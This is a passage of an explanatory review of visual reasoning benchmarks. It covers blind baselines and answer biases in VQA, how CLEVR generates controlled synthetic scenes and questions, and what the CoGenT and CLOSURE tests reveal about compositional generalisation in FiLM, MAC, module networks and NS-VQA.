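# Synthetic and Real Images in Visual Reasoning Benchmarks: Control, Realism and the Testing of Generalisation

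## What do visual reasoning benchmarks measure, and why do their images matter?

A visual reasoning benchmark is a set of images with questions and known answers, which researchers use to measure how well a computer model can draw conclusions from a picture. Most of these benchmarks use visual question answering (VQA), a format in which the model receives an image and a question in ordinary words and must reply in words. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of this task in *VQA* and built the first large dataset for it, with 614,163 questions that crowd workers wrote about 204,721 photographs. Ten other people answered each question, and a model earned full marks for any answer that at least three of them gave.

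Some questions about an image are simple to answer and others take several steps. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019), which introduced a later photograph benchmark of the same name, gives examples of both for one picture of fruit and a bowl. To answer "What color is the fruit on the right side, red or green?", a model has to find one object and identify its colour. "Is there any milk in the bowl to the left of the apple?" is harder because the model has to find the apple, find the bowl to its left and check what the bowl holds, and a mistake at any step can make the answer wrong. "Reasoning" in this field mostly means chains of steps like these, made up of locating, comparing, counting and combining conditions with "and" or "or".

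A model that gets the milk question wrong may have mistaken the bowl for a plate, or it may have recognised everything but mistakenly looked to the right. If it gets the question right, it may have been lucky, since the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". The tester cannot distinguish these cases by the score alone and also has to know what the image contains and which steps the question requires.

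### Scene graphs and functional programs

Two kinds of record supply that knowledge. A scene graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. For a photograph of a red apple on a white table, it would have one entry for the apple, marked "red", one for the table, marked "white", and a link "on" running from the apple to the table. A functional program is the question rewritten as a chain of simple operations. Hudson and Manning give the example "What color is the apple on the white table?", which becomes, in outline:

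select table → filter white → relate "on" to apple → query colour

A computer can run this chain on the scene graph. It collects the tables, keeps the white one, follows the "on" link to the apple and reads off "red". Nobody has to look at the picture to produce the correct answer. The chain also shows which skills the question requires, so a tester can score counting questions separately from comparison questions.

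The scene graph could also replace a model's vision component, as Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) point out in *CLEVR*, a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes. They call this condition perfect sight, and any errors that remain under it come from reasoning.

CLEVR generates each scene graph by computer and then renders the image from it, so the graph is complete. GQA uses photographs, so people had to write its scene graphs afterwards from what they saw.

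### Guessing without looking

The early photograph datasets had no such records, and it took researchers some time to measure how misleading they were. Photographs reflect regularities in the world. Most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden, as Hudson and Manning put it, so a model that has learned this can answer "What colour is the tomato?" without using the photograph. A question-conditional bias is a pattern that gives away the answer from the question alone. Researchers measure it with a blind baseline, a model that receives the question but no image.

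Agrawal and colleagues ran such a baseline on their own dataset, now known as VQA 1.0. The blind model scored 50.4%, and the same design with access to the image scored 57.8%. People scored 83.3% with the image but 40.8% without it, almost ten points below the blind model. The blind model had therefore presumably learned the habits of the people who wrote the questions, as well as facts about the world.

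*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions in the VQA dataset that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". The workers who wrote the questions could see the image, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one. A model could score 87% on questions that began "Do you see a" by always answering "yes", without reading the rest of the question.

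To remedy this, they paired the images. For each question, a worker looked at 24 similar photographs and picked one to which the same question applied but with a different answer. A blind model gives the same answer for both pictures, so it should get one of them wrong. The resulting dataset, VQA 2.0, was harder. When they trained the strongest model on the old data, its accuracy fell from 60.4% on the old test to 54.2% on the new one.

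The pairing reduced the bias but did not remove it. Hudson and Manning report that blind models still answered 67% of the binary (yes/no) questions and 27% of the open ones correctly in VQA 2.0. The 27% is stronger evidence of bias than the 67%. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every yes/no question already earned 61.2%, probably in part because the three-out-of-ten scoring rule can accept both "yes" and "no" when people disagree. A constant answer earns only about 1% on the open questions, so nearly all of the blind models' score there came from patterns in the wording.

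Many newer benchmarks still have this problem. Current systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from enormous quantities of images and text and so bring far more background knowledge to a question than earlier systems did. For *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five VLMs only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks. They discarded 40.7% of the questions because the models answered them too well without the picture. On AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, text-only accuracy was 66.7%. In *MIRAGE* (2026), four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions explain some of the remaining accuracy, but not all of it.

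Besides background knowledge, patterns in the question text can help a model answer without seeing the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trained a blind model on part of a benchmark's question text and tested it on the rest. On two benchmarks with template-written questions, this raised the blind model's score by 17.9 and 13.1 points. On MMMU, a test of expert knowledge, the training helped little, but GPT-4o already answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without any image. Designers who use templates still have to remove bias themselves, though templates give them the means to do it. Careful design can greatly reduce how much models can answer without images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six openly available models scored between 1% and 9% with no image.

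A blind baseline marks the bottom of the useful range of scores, and human accuracy usually marks the top. But human accuracy often goes unreported, and it depends on how people are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced VQA benchmarks and found no human score in 52 of them. They then put 960 two-option questions to people under several conditions. Participants who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right, and those who read the question first and took their time got 81.0%. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first score, and six beat the second.

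### Clever Hans

CLEVR is named after Clever Hans, a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to do sums, read and recognise musical notes, and gave his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts examined the pair in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions one at a time and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. The horse's responses were 90 to 100% correct when the questioner knew the answer, but at most 10% correct when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could certainly see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not.

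Hans was responding to small cues. After posing a problem, the questioner bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was making these movements.

An earlier trial with smaller blinders nearly gave the opposite result. In 39 of 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had peeked, and 72% of those answers were correct. Von Osten counted these doubtful tests as ones in which Hans had not seen the questioner. By that count, Hans got about half his questions right without seeing anybody, which would leave his ability unexplained.

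Johnson and colleagues had the same worry about models that learn from statistical patterns. In their example, people tend to ask "What covers the ground?" about a photograph when the ground has snow on it, so a model can correctly answer "snow" without having understood the scene.

Hans also shows the limit of a blind baseline. He scored 6% without sight, which proves that he needed his eyes but not that he used them to count. Pfungst noted that the horse never seemed to look at the objects he was supposed to be counting. A model can likewise depend on the image but rely on the wrong thing in it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this a shortcut, a rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. In one of their examples, a model recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, because it had relied on the grass.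 Another model detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. In VQA, a shortcut is any way of reaching the right answer without the reasoning the question's author intended.

### New examples, new combinations, new kinds of image

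A test exposes a shortcut when it differs from the training data in a way that makes the shortcut fail, so it matters exactly what is new about the test. People use "generalise" in at least three senses when they talk about models.

A model may handle new examples of the same kind. To test this, the tester shuffles one collection of images and sets part of it aside, so the test images are new but come from the same source as the training images. Geirhos and colleagues show how little this test can reveal. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement because it had learned to use the corners instead of the shapes. When the shapes appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

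Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on red horses and white dogs, which should be able to answer "white" when first shown a white horse and asked its colour. Benchmark makers test this with a compositional split, which keeps chosen combinations out of the training data. This requires knowing what the model has already been trained on. Testers often do not know this for models trained on web-scale data, which *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes as opaque.

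Alternatively, the images themselves may be of a new kind. The pneumonia model faced this when it was given scans from other hospitals, as does a model trained on rendered scenes and tested on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues group both sorts of change under "out-of-distribution" testing. Keeping them separate is useful when comparing synthetic and real images, because a model can handle unfamiliar combinations of rendered cubes and still fail on photographs of a kitchen.

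Changing a test can also make it unfair. VQA-CP rearranges the VQA datasets so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. Hudson and Manning object that this may unfairly penalise models for making educated guesses, which are sensible when there is nothing better to go on. They would rather balance the answers so that guessing earns little. Their objection seems right up to a point, but a model that has the image has better evidence than the usual answers.

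### Controllability and realism

The choice of images depends mainly on two properties, controllability and realism. Controllability is how well a benchmark's maker can set, vary and know what each image and question contains. Realism is how closely the images and questions resemble those that people encounter outside the test.

To test whether a model sees the colour of bananas, a tester needs bananas of many colours, because a model shown only yellow ones can be right by always answering "yellow". When Goyal and colleagues asked workers to find a similar photograph with a different answer, the workers gave up on 22% of the questions, and "What color is the banana?" was a typical failure. Earlier researchers, who used clipart, had told people to edit the scene until the answer changed. A tester can easily render a blue banana and knows the correct answer. But a model that names the colour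 of a clean, computer-drawn banana may still fail on a real one, half hidden in a shopping bag under a yellow lamp.

Supporters of synthetic images and supporters of photographs both recognise the difficulty. Johnson and colleagues warn that a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's small world might score well there and be useless elsewhere, and they advise using CLEVR together with other datasets. Hudson and Manning object that synthetic images lack the realism and diversity of photographs. The problem is older than computer vision. *On the generalization of tones*, a hearing-research article, retells the story of Clever Hans as a lesson in experimental control, then warns that psychologists' overuse of simplified tones has distorted their picture of how people hear.

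Image generators can now produce some of the realistic pictures that a camera could not take. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used them to make pictures of 91 well-known animals, each with one extra leg. Asked how many legs a dog in these pictures has, a model relying on prior knowledge would answer four, so it has to use the image to answer five.

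## How does CLEVR use synthetic images to control what it tests?

In CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues gave up realistic images to control what the images contain. One program generates a scene and renders it. Another generates questions about the scene and computes the answers from the data used to render it, so nobody has to label the images. In 2016 they produced 100,000 images this way, with 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 were unique.

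### Making the scene

Every CLEVR object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, comes in two sizes and eight colours, and looks like either shiny "metal" or matte "rubber". That makes 96 kinds of object. The generator puts between three and ten objects in a scene and picks their kinds and positions at random. This removes the regularities in photographs that help a blind model guess answers. A CLEVR cube is as likely to be purple as gray, so its shape gives no clue to its colour.

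*CLEVR Image Generation*, the manual for the released code, describes how the images are made. The script starts with a standard scene in Blender, a 3D graphics program, containing a ground plane, a camera and several lights. It shifts the camera and lights slightly at random, then adds the objects one by one. It rejects a position if the new object would be too close to another, or almost level with it from left to right or from front to back. If it cannot place an object after a set number of attempts, it clears the scene and starts again.

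The script also checks that no object is hidden. It renders a rough copy of the scene without lighting, gives each object its own flat colour, and counts the pixels of each colour. At least 100 pixels of every object must be visible in a 320 by 240 image. The final rendering took about four seconds per image on a powerful graphics card of the time, so one card could have produced all 100,000 images in less than five days.

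These checks help testers attribute wrong answers to the model rather than the image. If a cube were completely hidden behind a cylinder, the correct answer to "How many cubes are there?" would count a cube that nobody could see.

Spatial words were harder to control. Whether people call a cup "behind" a kettle depends on where they stand and on the context, and Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to generate questions that matched this usage. They used geometry instead. They took the direction in which the camera points and flattened it onto the ground, which gives an arrow *b* pointing away from the viewer. If two objects stand at ground positions *p* and *q*, the first is behind the second exactly when

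(*p* − *q*) · *b* > 0,

which means that the first lies further along the arrow. They defined "in front", "left" and "right" in the same way. Only the one direction counts, so a cube in the far right corner is "behind" a sphere at the front left, although few people would describe it like that.

This definition always gives a single answer but is somewhat unnatural. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, asked crowd workers to write their own questions about CLEVR images and found that they used "left" and "right" differently from the generated questions.

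### Running a question on a scene

The generator writes each question as a functional program built from a small set of operations. Besides filtering, relating and querying, these operations can count objects, check whether any exist, combine two sets with "and" or "or", compare two numbers or two attributes, or find everything that shares an attribute with a given object.

Here is an invented scene with four objects. The positions are distances on the ground, measured from the centre of the view.

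| Object | Description | To the right | To the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | large yellow metal sphere | −1 | 0 |
| B | small blue rubber cube | 2 | 1 |
| C | large brown metal cube | −3 | 2 |
| D | small red rubber cylinder | 3 | −2 |

The question is "What colour is the cube to the right of the sphere?" Its program has seven steps:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene (take everything) | A, B, C, D |
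| 2 | filter shape: sphere | A |
| 3 | unique | A |
| 4 | relate: right | B, D |
| 5 | filter shape: cube | B |
| 6 | unique | B |
| 7 | query colour | blue |

"Unique" checks that exactly one object is left. If C were also to the right of the sphere, step 5 would leave two cubes and step 6 would fail, because "the cube" could mean either of them. Johnson and colleagues call such a question ill-posed. If C were missing, the program would return "blue", but a model could find the only cube in the scene without using the sphere. They call this a degenerate question. The generator has to avoid both kinds, because an ill-posed question has no correct answer and a degenerate one doesn't test the spatial reasoning it appears to test.

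### Writing a million questions

CLEVR's questions fall into 90 families. The questions in each family share one program with blanks in it, and a family has about four wordings on average. Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two wordings per family themselves and had crowd workers rephrase them. The generator also swaps in synonyms, such as "ball" for "sphere" or "shiny" for "metal".

*CLEVR Question Generation*, the manual for CLEVR's question generator, gives one question family in full. The family produces questions such as "How big is the red thing left of the metal cube?" in six wordings. It has nine blanks: a size, colour, material and shape for each of the two objects, and a relation between them. The generator may leave any blank except the relation empty. The size of the object being asked about must always stay empty, since the family could otherwise produce "What size is the big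 thing left of the sphere?", which contains its own answer. A similar rule in another family prevents "Are there an equal number of spheres and balls?"

Even with that rule, there are 139,968 ways to fill in this one template. The first object has 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 possible descriptions, counting "not mentioned" as an option for each attribute. The second has 108 because its size is fixed as empty. There are four possible relations between the two. Nearly all of these combinations are useless for any particular scene. Some templates have as many as 19 blanks, so the generator cannot fill them at random and discard the failures.

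CLEVR's question generator fills the blanks in a question template in order and runs the unfinished program on the scene graph after each step. If the scene has no sphere, the generator drops every question about something "to the right of the sphere" without trying the remaining blanks. This is a depth-first search with pruning. It depends on a complete record of the scene, so it would be much less reliable on a photograph whose scene graph had missing objects.

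An early version of the code, which the first author posted on GitHub as jcjohnson, suggests that the filter let some degenerate questions through. For many templates, the search deliberately kept a few relations that ruled nothing out, up to about one in ten of the options at that step. The released dataset may therefore contain some degenerate questions.

The last step evens out the answers, so that a blind model gains little from recognising a family's wording. The generator counts the answers in each family and rejects a new question if its answer is already too common, a method called rejection sampling. In jcjohnson's version, an answer was too common once its count passed 1.1 times that of the second most common answer. With 20 questions answered "no", the limit for "yes" would be 22, so a generator that already had 23 "yes" answers would reject any more until it had added another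 "no".

Counting questions needed a looser rule. Their answers run from 0 to 10, but scenes have at most ten objects and most questions concern only a few of them, so an answer of 9 is very rare. Jcjohnson's code let an answer be up to five times as common as the median one. Johnson and colleagues describe this as pushing towards an even distribution without enforcing it, and the unevenness shows in the results.

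### What the control made measurable in 2016

Johnson and colleagues trained and tested six systems, all typical of 2016 and long since surpassed. Two worked without the image. One always gave the most common answer for the type of question, and the other was a small neural network that processed only the words. Of the four that received the image, the strongest used "stacked attention". It divided the image into a grid, weighted the cells according to the question, and chose an answer from the weighted sum.

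Overall, the stacked attention model scored 68.5% and the blind network 46.8%. People scored 92.6% on a sample of 5,500 questions. The totals are less informative than the scores by question type, which the programs make it possible to separate:

| Question type | Most common answer | Blind network | Stacked attention | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there such an object? | 50% | 61% | 71% | 97% |
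| How many are there? | 35% | 42% | 52% | 87% |
| Are two counts equal? | 51% | 63% | 60% | 79% |
| What colour is it? | 12% | 13% | 81% | 95% |
| Do two objects share an attribute? | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 94–98% |

Every model performed at about chance level on questions such as whether the cube was the same size as the sphere. Yet the stacked attention model could name the size of a single object 87% of the time, so it apparently had the information it needed but could not compare the sizes of two objects. Johnson and colleagues suggested that such models needed some form of short-term memory, and that the attention mechanism might be unable to attend to two objects at once.

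This explanation for the failure did not last long. In 2017, Johnson and colleagues retrained the stacked attention model and changed only its final stage, replacing a single linear step with a small multi-layer network. Accuracy on attribute comparisons rose from 50–56% to 70–72%, although the model became worse at naming colours (73%, down from 83%). *FiLM* (2017) lists another team's version of stacked attention at 75.4% on attribute comparisons. The linear step probably failed because it adds up the evidence from each object separately, while "same" and "different" depend on the pair. Two large spheres and two small spheres should both be judged the same size, while one of each should be judged different, and no simple sum of "large" and "small" scores can do that. CLEVR had correctly shown which skill was missing, but researchers had to change the model to find out why.

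#### Relations and branches

Since each question's program lists its steps, Johnson and colleagues could also compare questions that differed in one respect. They divided questions with exactly one relation by the kind of relation. The stacked attention model answered 93% of attribute questions correctly when the relation was spatial ("What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?") and 78% when it was a shared attribute ("What color is the cube that is the same size as the sphere?"). Johnson and colleagues again suggested that memory was the cause, because the model has to store the sphere's size while it locates the cube.

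CLEVR also compares chain and tree questions that have two spatial relations. In a chain, each step depends on the one before, as in finding the red thing, then the sphere to its left, then the cube to the right of that sphere. In a tree, two searches run separately and the program keeps only the objects that both find, such as cubes that are right of the sphere and also left of the red thing. On questions about attributes, the stacked attention model answered 92% of the chains and 74% of the trees correctly. On counting questions, it answered 55% and 48% correctly, and no model did better than the blind network on the trees.

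#### Long questions that are really short

CLEVR questions can be more than 40 words long. Johnson and colleagues measured a question's size by the number of operations in its program and were surprised to find that accuracy on attribute questions was unrelated to size.

The reason is that a model can often skip part of a question. In the invented scene above, the program has seven steps, but a model could get the right answer without recognising the sphere. B is the only cube with anything on its left, so the five-step question "What colour is a cube to the right of something?" also gives "blue". The model still needs the relation, because the answer to "What colour is a cube?" could be blue or brown.

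Johnson and colleagues call the shorter version the effective question. To find it, a computer starts at the innermost operation and works outwards. At each step, it replaces everything inside with the whole scene, runs the remaining program, and checks whether the answer stays the same. The smallest program that passes is the effective question, and its number of operations is the effective size. The full question need not be degenerate. In the invented scene, "the cube" on its own could mean B or C, so a speaker would need the rest of the sentence to show which one was meant.

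An example in the CLEVR paper shows how much of a question can be unnecessary for answering it. The question asks for the shape of a large object. To find that object as intended, a model has to start from a purple shiny thing, go to the rubber cylinder on its right, then to the large blue cylinder in front of that, and finally to the large object on the left. In that image, every large object to the left of a cylinder was also a cylinder, so the effective question was "What shape is a large object left of a cylinder?"

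When Johnson and colleagues plotted accuracy against effective size, it fell steadily for all the models. The raw length of the questions had hidden how hard long chains of reasoning were. Any benchmark that claims to require many steps may have the same problem, since some of its steps may be optional. Checking this requires a program for each question and a complete scene graph on which to run shortened versions of the program.

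#### Left of the sphere, or just on the left?

A model can also treat a relation between objects as a position in the image. In the invented scene, B is the only cube in the right half of the image, so a model that took "to the right of the sphere" to mean "on the right" would answer correctly without finding the sphere.

Johnson and colleagues set aside questions that a model could solve by absolute position. To find them, they changed the "relate" operation so that it ignores the object it receives and returns everything in the matching half of the image. If the program still gave the same answer, they excluded the question. On the remaining attribute questions, the stacked attention model did significantly worse. No model beat the blind network on the remaining counting questions, and none beat always giving the most common answer on the remaining existence questions. They concluded that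 the models had not learned what the spatial words mean.

Some spatial questions can be answered with a shortcut based on the halves of the image, which does not work for questions about "the same size". The earlier gap between 93% and 78% may therefore be due partly to this shortcut and only partly to the demands on memory.

### CoGenT: swapping the colours

The results so far come from test scenes of the same kind as the training scenes. To find out whether models could handle new combinations, Johnson and colleagues built the CLEVR Compositional Generalization Test, or CoGenT. It has two conditions:

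| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | gray, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinders | red, green, purple, cyan | gray, blue, brown, yellow |
| Spheres | all eight colours | all eight colours |

A model trains on 70,000 images from condition A and is then tested on new images from both conditions. A red cube in condition B is a new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar shape. The same generator makes both sets of images, and only its list of permitted colours changes. Spheres serve as a control because their permitted colours are the same in both conditions, so a model that had become worse at colours would do worse on them too.

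The stacked attention model named the colours of spheres correctly 83.8% of the time in condition A and 83.5% in condition B, but its accuracy for cubes and cylinders fell from 85.2% to 51.1%. The sphere results show that it could still recognise colours in condition B, so it must have partly relied on an object's shape to decide its colour. It was also using the colour in the image, since guessing among eight colours would give 12.5%.

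The blind network shows the same bias more clearly. On cubes and cylinders, it scored 20.2% in condition A but 7.4% in condition B, which is worse than guessing. It had learned which colours go with the word "cube", and those colours were wrong after the swap.

The stacked attention model's accuracy at telling metal from rubber on cubes and cylinders fell less, from 90.0% to 80.8%. In training, each shape and each colour had appeared in both materials, so the model had no fixed pairing with material to learn.

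Stronger models had the same weakness. The 2017 model of Johnson and colleagues translated a question into a program, then ran it with small neural networks, one for each operation. It scored 96.6% on all questions in condition A and 73.7% in condition B. Johnson and colleagues did not find this surprising, because training without red cubes does not force a model to learn that "red" is a colour and not a shape. The model did see red spheres, but every other red object it saw was a cylinder, so training never penalised it for treating "red and not a sphere" as meaning "cylinder".

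*Transparency by Design* (2018) presents a model that scored 98.8% in condition A and 75.4% in condition B. The paper's error analysis showed that the model could identify "brown" on any shape, but its recognition of shapes depended heavily on the colours it had seen them in. The headline scores of the two models are nearly identical, so they could not have revealed this. The analysis was again possible because the contents of each scene were known.

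Models could learn the new combinations from a small amount of extra training. After training on 30,000 questions about 3,000 condition B images, the 2017 model reached 92.7% accuracy in condition B. But its accuracy in condition A fell to 76.1%, so it seems to have lost the old pairings as it learned the new ones. *Transparency by Design* reports 96.9% in condition A and 96.3% in condition B after extra training, so a model could retain both sets. This is a weaker achievement than the one CoGenT was built to measure, because the model had already seen the new combinations in training.

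CoGenT is narrow by design. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj point out that it changes only how attributes are paired, keeping lighting, clutter and camera the same, and they recommend treating CLEVR and CoGenT as a "unit test", the software term for a check of one part in isolation. Failing CoGenT reveals a specific fault in a model, but passing shows only that the model can separate colour from shape.

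### The biases that survived

Despite these controls, the blind network, which never saw the images, still beat guessing on some questions. It did no better than guessing on questions about an object's colour, size, material or shape, as Johnson and colleagues intended. But it answered 61% of the existence questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and 42% of the counting questions. Always giving the most common answer to counting questions scored 35%, whereas it would score about 9% if all eleven answers were equally common.

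Existence questions leak information about their answers through their length. Suppose six objects are placed at random. The chance that at least one is red is 55%, but the chance that at least one is a large red metal cube is only 6%. A longer description is more likely to match nothing, so "no" becomes the better guess. The generator balanced "yes" and "no" within each family, but a family includes both short and long versions of a question, so it can be balanced overall while its short questions lean towards "yes" and its long ones towards "no".

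Johnson and colleagues suspected this mechanism, and proposed a similar one for questions that compare two counts, where the group with the longer description tends to be smaller. The blind network scored 73% on "fewer than" questions and 71% on "more than" questions. It scored 63% on whether two counts were equal, and no model with access to the image did better. To remove the bias, the generator would have had to balance the answers separately for each length of description.

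Blind baselines do not reveal another weakness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVR-Ref+*, reused CLEVR's scenes for a task in which a model must pick out the objects that a phrase describes. They noticed that the original generator had in effect flipped a coin for each of the four attributes to decide whether to mention it. Eleven times out of sixteen, this gives a description with at least two attributes, which usually matches very few objects in the scene. In "the small blue rubber cube to the right of the sphere", the words "small blue rubber cube" are often enough to find the object. A model that uses this shortcut has to look at the image but can ignore the relation.

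Liu and colleagues changed the order of the choices. Their generator lists every possible combination of attributes and counts the objects in the scene that each one matches. It picks one of those counts at random, then picks a description that matches that many objects. Vague descriptions such as "the cubes" therefore come up more often, and the model needs the rest of the phrase to identify the right objects.

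## Do models that master CLEVR cope with new combinations of familiar parts?

Within two years of its release, CLEVR looked solved. FiLM (2017) scored 97.7% and NS-VQA (2018) scored 99.8%, compared with 68.5% for the strongest system of 2016 and 92.6% for people. From these scores alone, one would expect both systems to answer almost any question written in CLEVR's vocabulary.

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) kept CLEVR's images and words but put familiar phrases into kinds of question where CLEVR had never used them. Most systems did much worse on most of the new questions, and some did no better than guessing.

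### How the systems work

FiLM and MAC are end-to-end networks, meaning that a single network maps the image and question to an answer, and all of it learns from the correct answers alone.

FiLM has an image network and a question network. The image network produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the picture some visual pattern occurs. The question network reads the words in order and turns them into a pair of numbers, γ and β, for each map. At several stages, FiLM rescales every map with its own pair:

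new map = γ × old map + β

If γ is close to zero for a pattern, that pattern has little effect on the later stages. The question therefore changes which patterns matter, but FiLM has no separate part for counting, comparing or any other step.

MAC, which Hudson and Manning designed before they made GQA, works in a fixed number of steps, 12 by default. At each step it derives an instruction from the question, uses that instruction and its memory of earlier steps to select part of the image, and adds the result to its memory. This resembles step-by-step reasoning, but MAC has to learn what each step should do.

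The 2017 model of Johnson and colleagues is a neural module network, which has a separate small network, or module, for each operation. For the question "How many cubes are the same size as the ball?", a translator turns the question into a program, and the system connects the modules for "ball", "same size", "cube" and "count" in that order. Bahdanau and colleagues call this model Tensor-NMN because each module passes a tensor, here a whole stack of feature maps, to the next.

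NS-VQA also translates the question into a program, but it uses ordinary code instead of neural modules to run it. It first converts the image into a scene graph, and the code then runs the program on that graph, much as CLEVR's generator does to compute the answers. Because the code was written for CLEVR, NS-VQA would need more adaptation and new data than FiLM or MAC to work on other images.

### The same scenes with rearranged questions

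CLEVR questions identify objects by position ("the cube left of the ball") or by a shared attribute ("the cube that is the same size as the ball"). The generator used positional phrases freely but restricted the "same as" phrases. They never appeared in questions that compare two objects or combine two conditions with "and" or "or". The object after "same as" always had a plain description, such as "the brown cube", and never one that related it to another object.

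Bahdanau and colleagues found seven kinds of question in which a "same as" phrase could replace a positional one, and made a test from each. The examples in the table follow these tests' templates.

| Test | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | A position inside a "same as" phrase | Is there a cube that is the same colour as the ball left of the cylinder? |
| embed_mat_spa | A "same as" phrase inside a position | Is there a cube left of the ball that is the same colour as the cylinder? |
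| compare_mat | "Same as" in a comparison | There is another ball that is the same size as the cube; does it have the same colour as the cylinder? |
| compare_mat_spa | The same, with a position added | There is another ball that is the same size as the cube; does it have the same colour as the thing behind the cylinder? |
| and_mat_spa | "Same as" after "and" | What colour is the thing that is left of the ball and is the same size as the cube? |
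| or_mat | "Same as" after "or" | How many things are balls or cubes that are the same colour as the cylinder? |
| or_mat_spa | The same, with a position added | How many things are balls behind the cylinder or cubes that are the same colour as the red thing? |

The name comes from mathematics, where the closure of a set contains everything an operation can produce from its members. Here the set is CLEVR's questions and the operation is swapping one kind of phrase for another.

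Each CLOSURE test has 3,600 questions about images from CLEVR's validation set, with answers computed by a program from CLEVR's scene graphs. The images are of the same kind as in training, so a drop in accuracy must come from the questions. CLEVR's own generalisation test, CoGenT, instead changes the scenes by swapping colours.

As a baseline for each test, Bahdanau and colleagues used the closest CLEVR questions, which have a positional phrase where the test questions have "same as". The counterpart of the embed_mat_spa example is "Is there a cube left of the ball that is behind the cylinder?" The two versions need programs of about the same length, so the difference in a model's scores shows how much the unfamiliar combination hurts its performance.

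They also tightened the question generator, which had checked only whether positional relations were necessary to the answer. They extended this check to "same as" relations. For the two counting tests, they allowed only the answers 1, 2 and 3, in equal numbers, so that a model could not benefit from CLEVR's uneven distribution of counts.

### Results

Bahdanau and colleagues trained each system five to ten times on CLEVR alone and averaged the accuracies. The last column gives roughly what a model would score by guessing among the plausible answers. For and_mat_spa, this score is calculated as if questions about size, material, shape and colour were equally common.

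| Test | FiLM | MAC | Tensor-NMN | NS-VQA | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | 93.4% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 98.3% | 50% |
| embed_mat_spa | 62.0% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 97.3% | 50% |
| compare_mat | 66.2% | 65.3% | 89.2% | 96.1% | 50% |
| compare_mat_spa | 65.8% | 66.2% | 89.8% | 95.4% | 50% |
| and_mat_spa | 41.4% | 63.7% | 37.6% | 33.3% | 36% |
| or_mat | 34.4% | 75.2% | 34.1% | 69.5% | 33% |
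| or_mat_spa | 35.2% | 70.4% | 25.5% | 50.4% | 33% |

On the baseline questions, all four systems scored between 91% and 100%, apart from FiLM's 75% on the counterpart of or_mat_spa.

FiLM scored 34.4% on or_mat, about what a model would get by guessing 1, 2 or 3 at random. It scored 91% on the counterpart with a positional phrase, so it could handle "or" and count. MAC lost between 20 and 35 points on every test except the first. (The paper's text gives the range as 15% to 35%, but its tables show no loss below 20 points on these tests.) On the comparison tests, MAC scored only about 16 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

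NS-VQA had a different pattern, losing less than five points on the four tests without "and" or "or" but falling from 100% to 33.3% on and_mat_spa. Its code runs every correct program correctly, so the errors probably come from the translator, which was never trained on a "same as" phrase next to "and".

The averages hide large differences between training runs. NS-VQA scored 100% on CLEVR with almost no variation between runs, but its standard deviation on or_mat was 28 points. Two copies of the same system can therefore score the same on CLEVR but very differently on CLOSURE. CLEVR's training questions apparently did not determine how a model should treat the new combinations, so the outcome depended on chance during training. MAC's results also depended on the version of the code. On or_mat, the original software scored 57.8% and the version in the table scored 75.2%, both well below the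 baseline.

In *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the questions in one of the tests, embed_mat_spa, are ambiguous. In the example in the first table, either the cube or the ball could be the thing that matches the cylinder, but CLOSURE accepts only the second reading. Bogin and colleagues worked out the answers under both readings and gave each model the higher of its two scores. Averaged over all seven tests, MAC then scored 72.4% and FiLM 60.1%. The original scores average 73.8% and 56.9%, so the ambiguity explains little of the failure.

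### Are the modules to blame, or the translator?

A module network can fail because it translated the question into the wrong program or because its modules did not work together. To separate the two causes, Bahdanau and colleagues gave the networks the true program for each question.

Tensor-NMN still did worse than its baseline on six of the seven tests. This was the most surprising result, since the reason for building a network from modules is that they should recombine freely. On or_mat, the network had a separate module for every operation and the correct order for connecting them, yet it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

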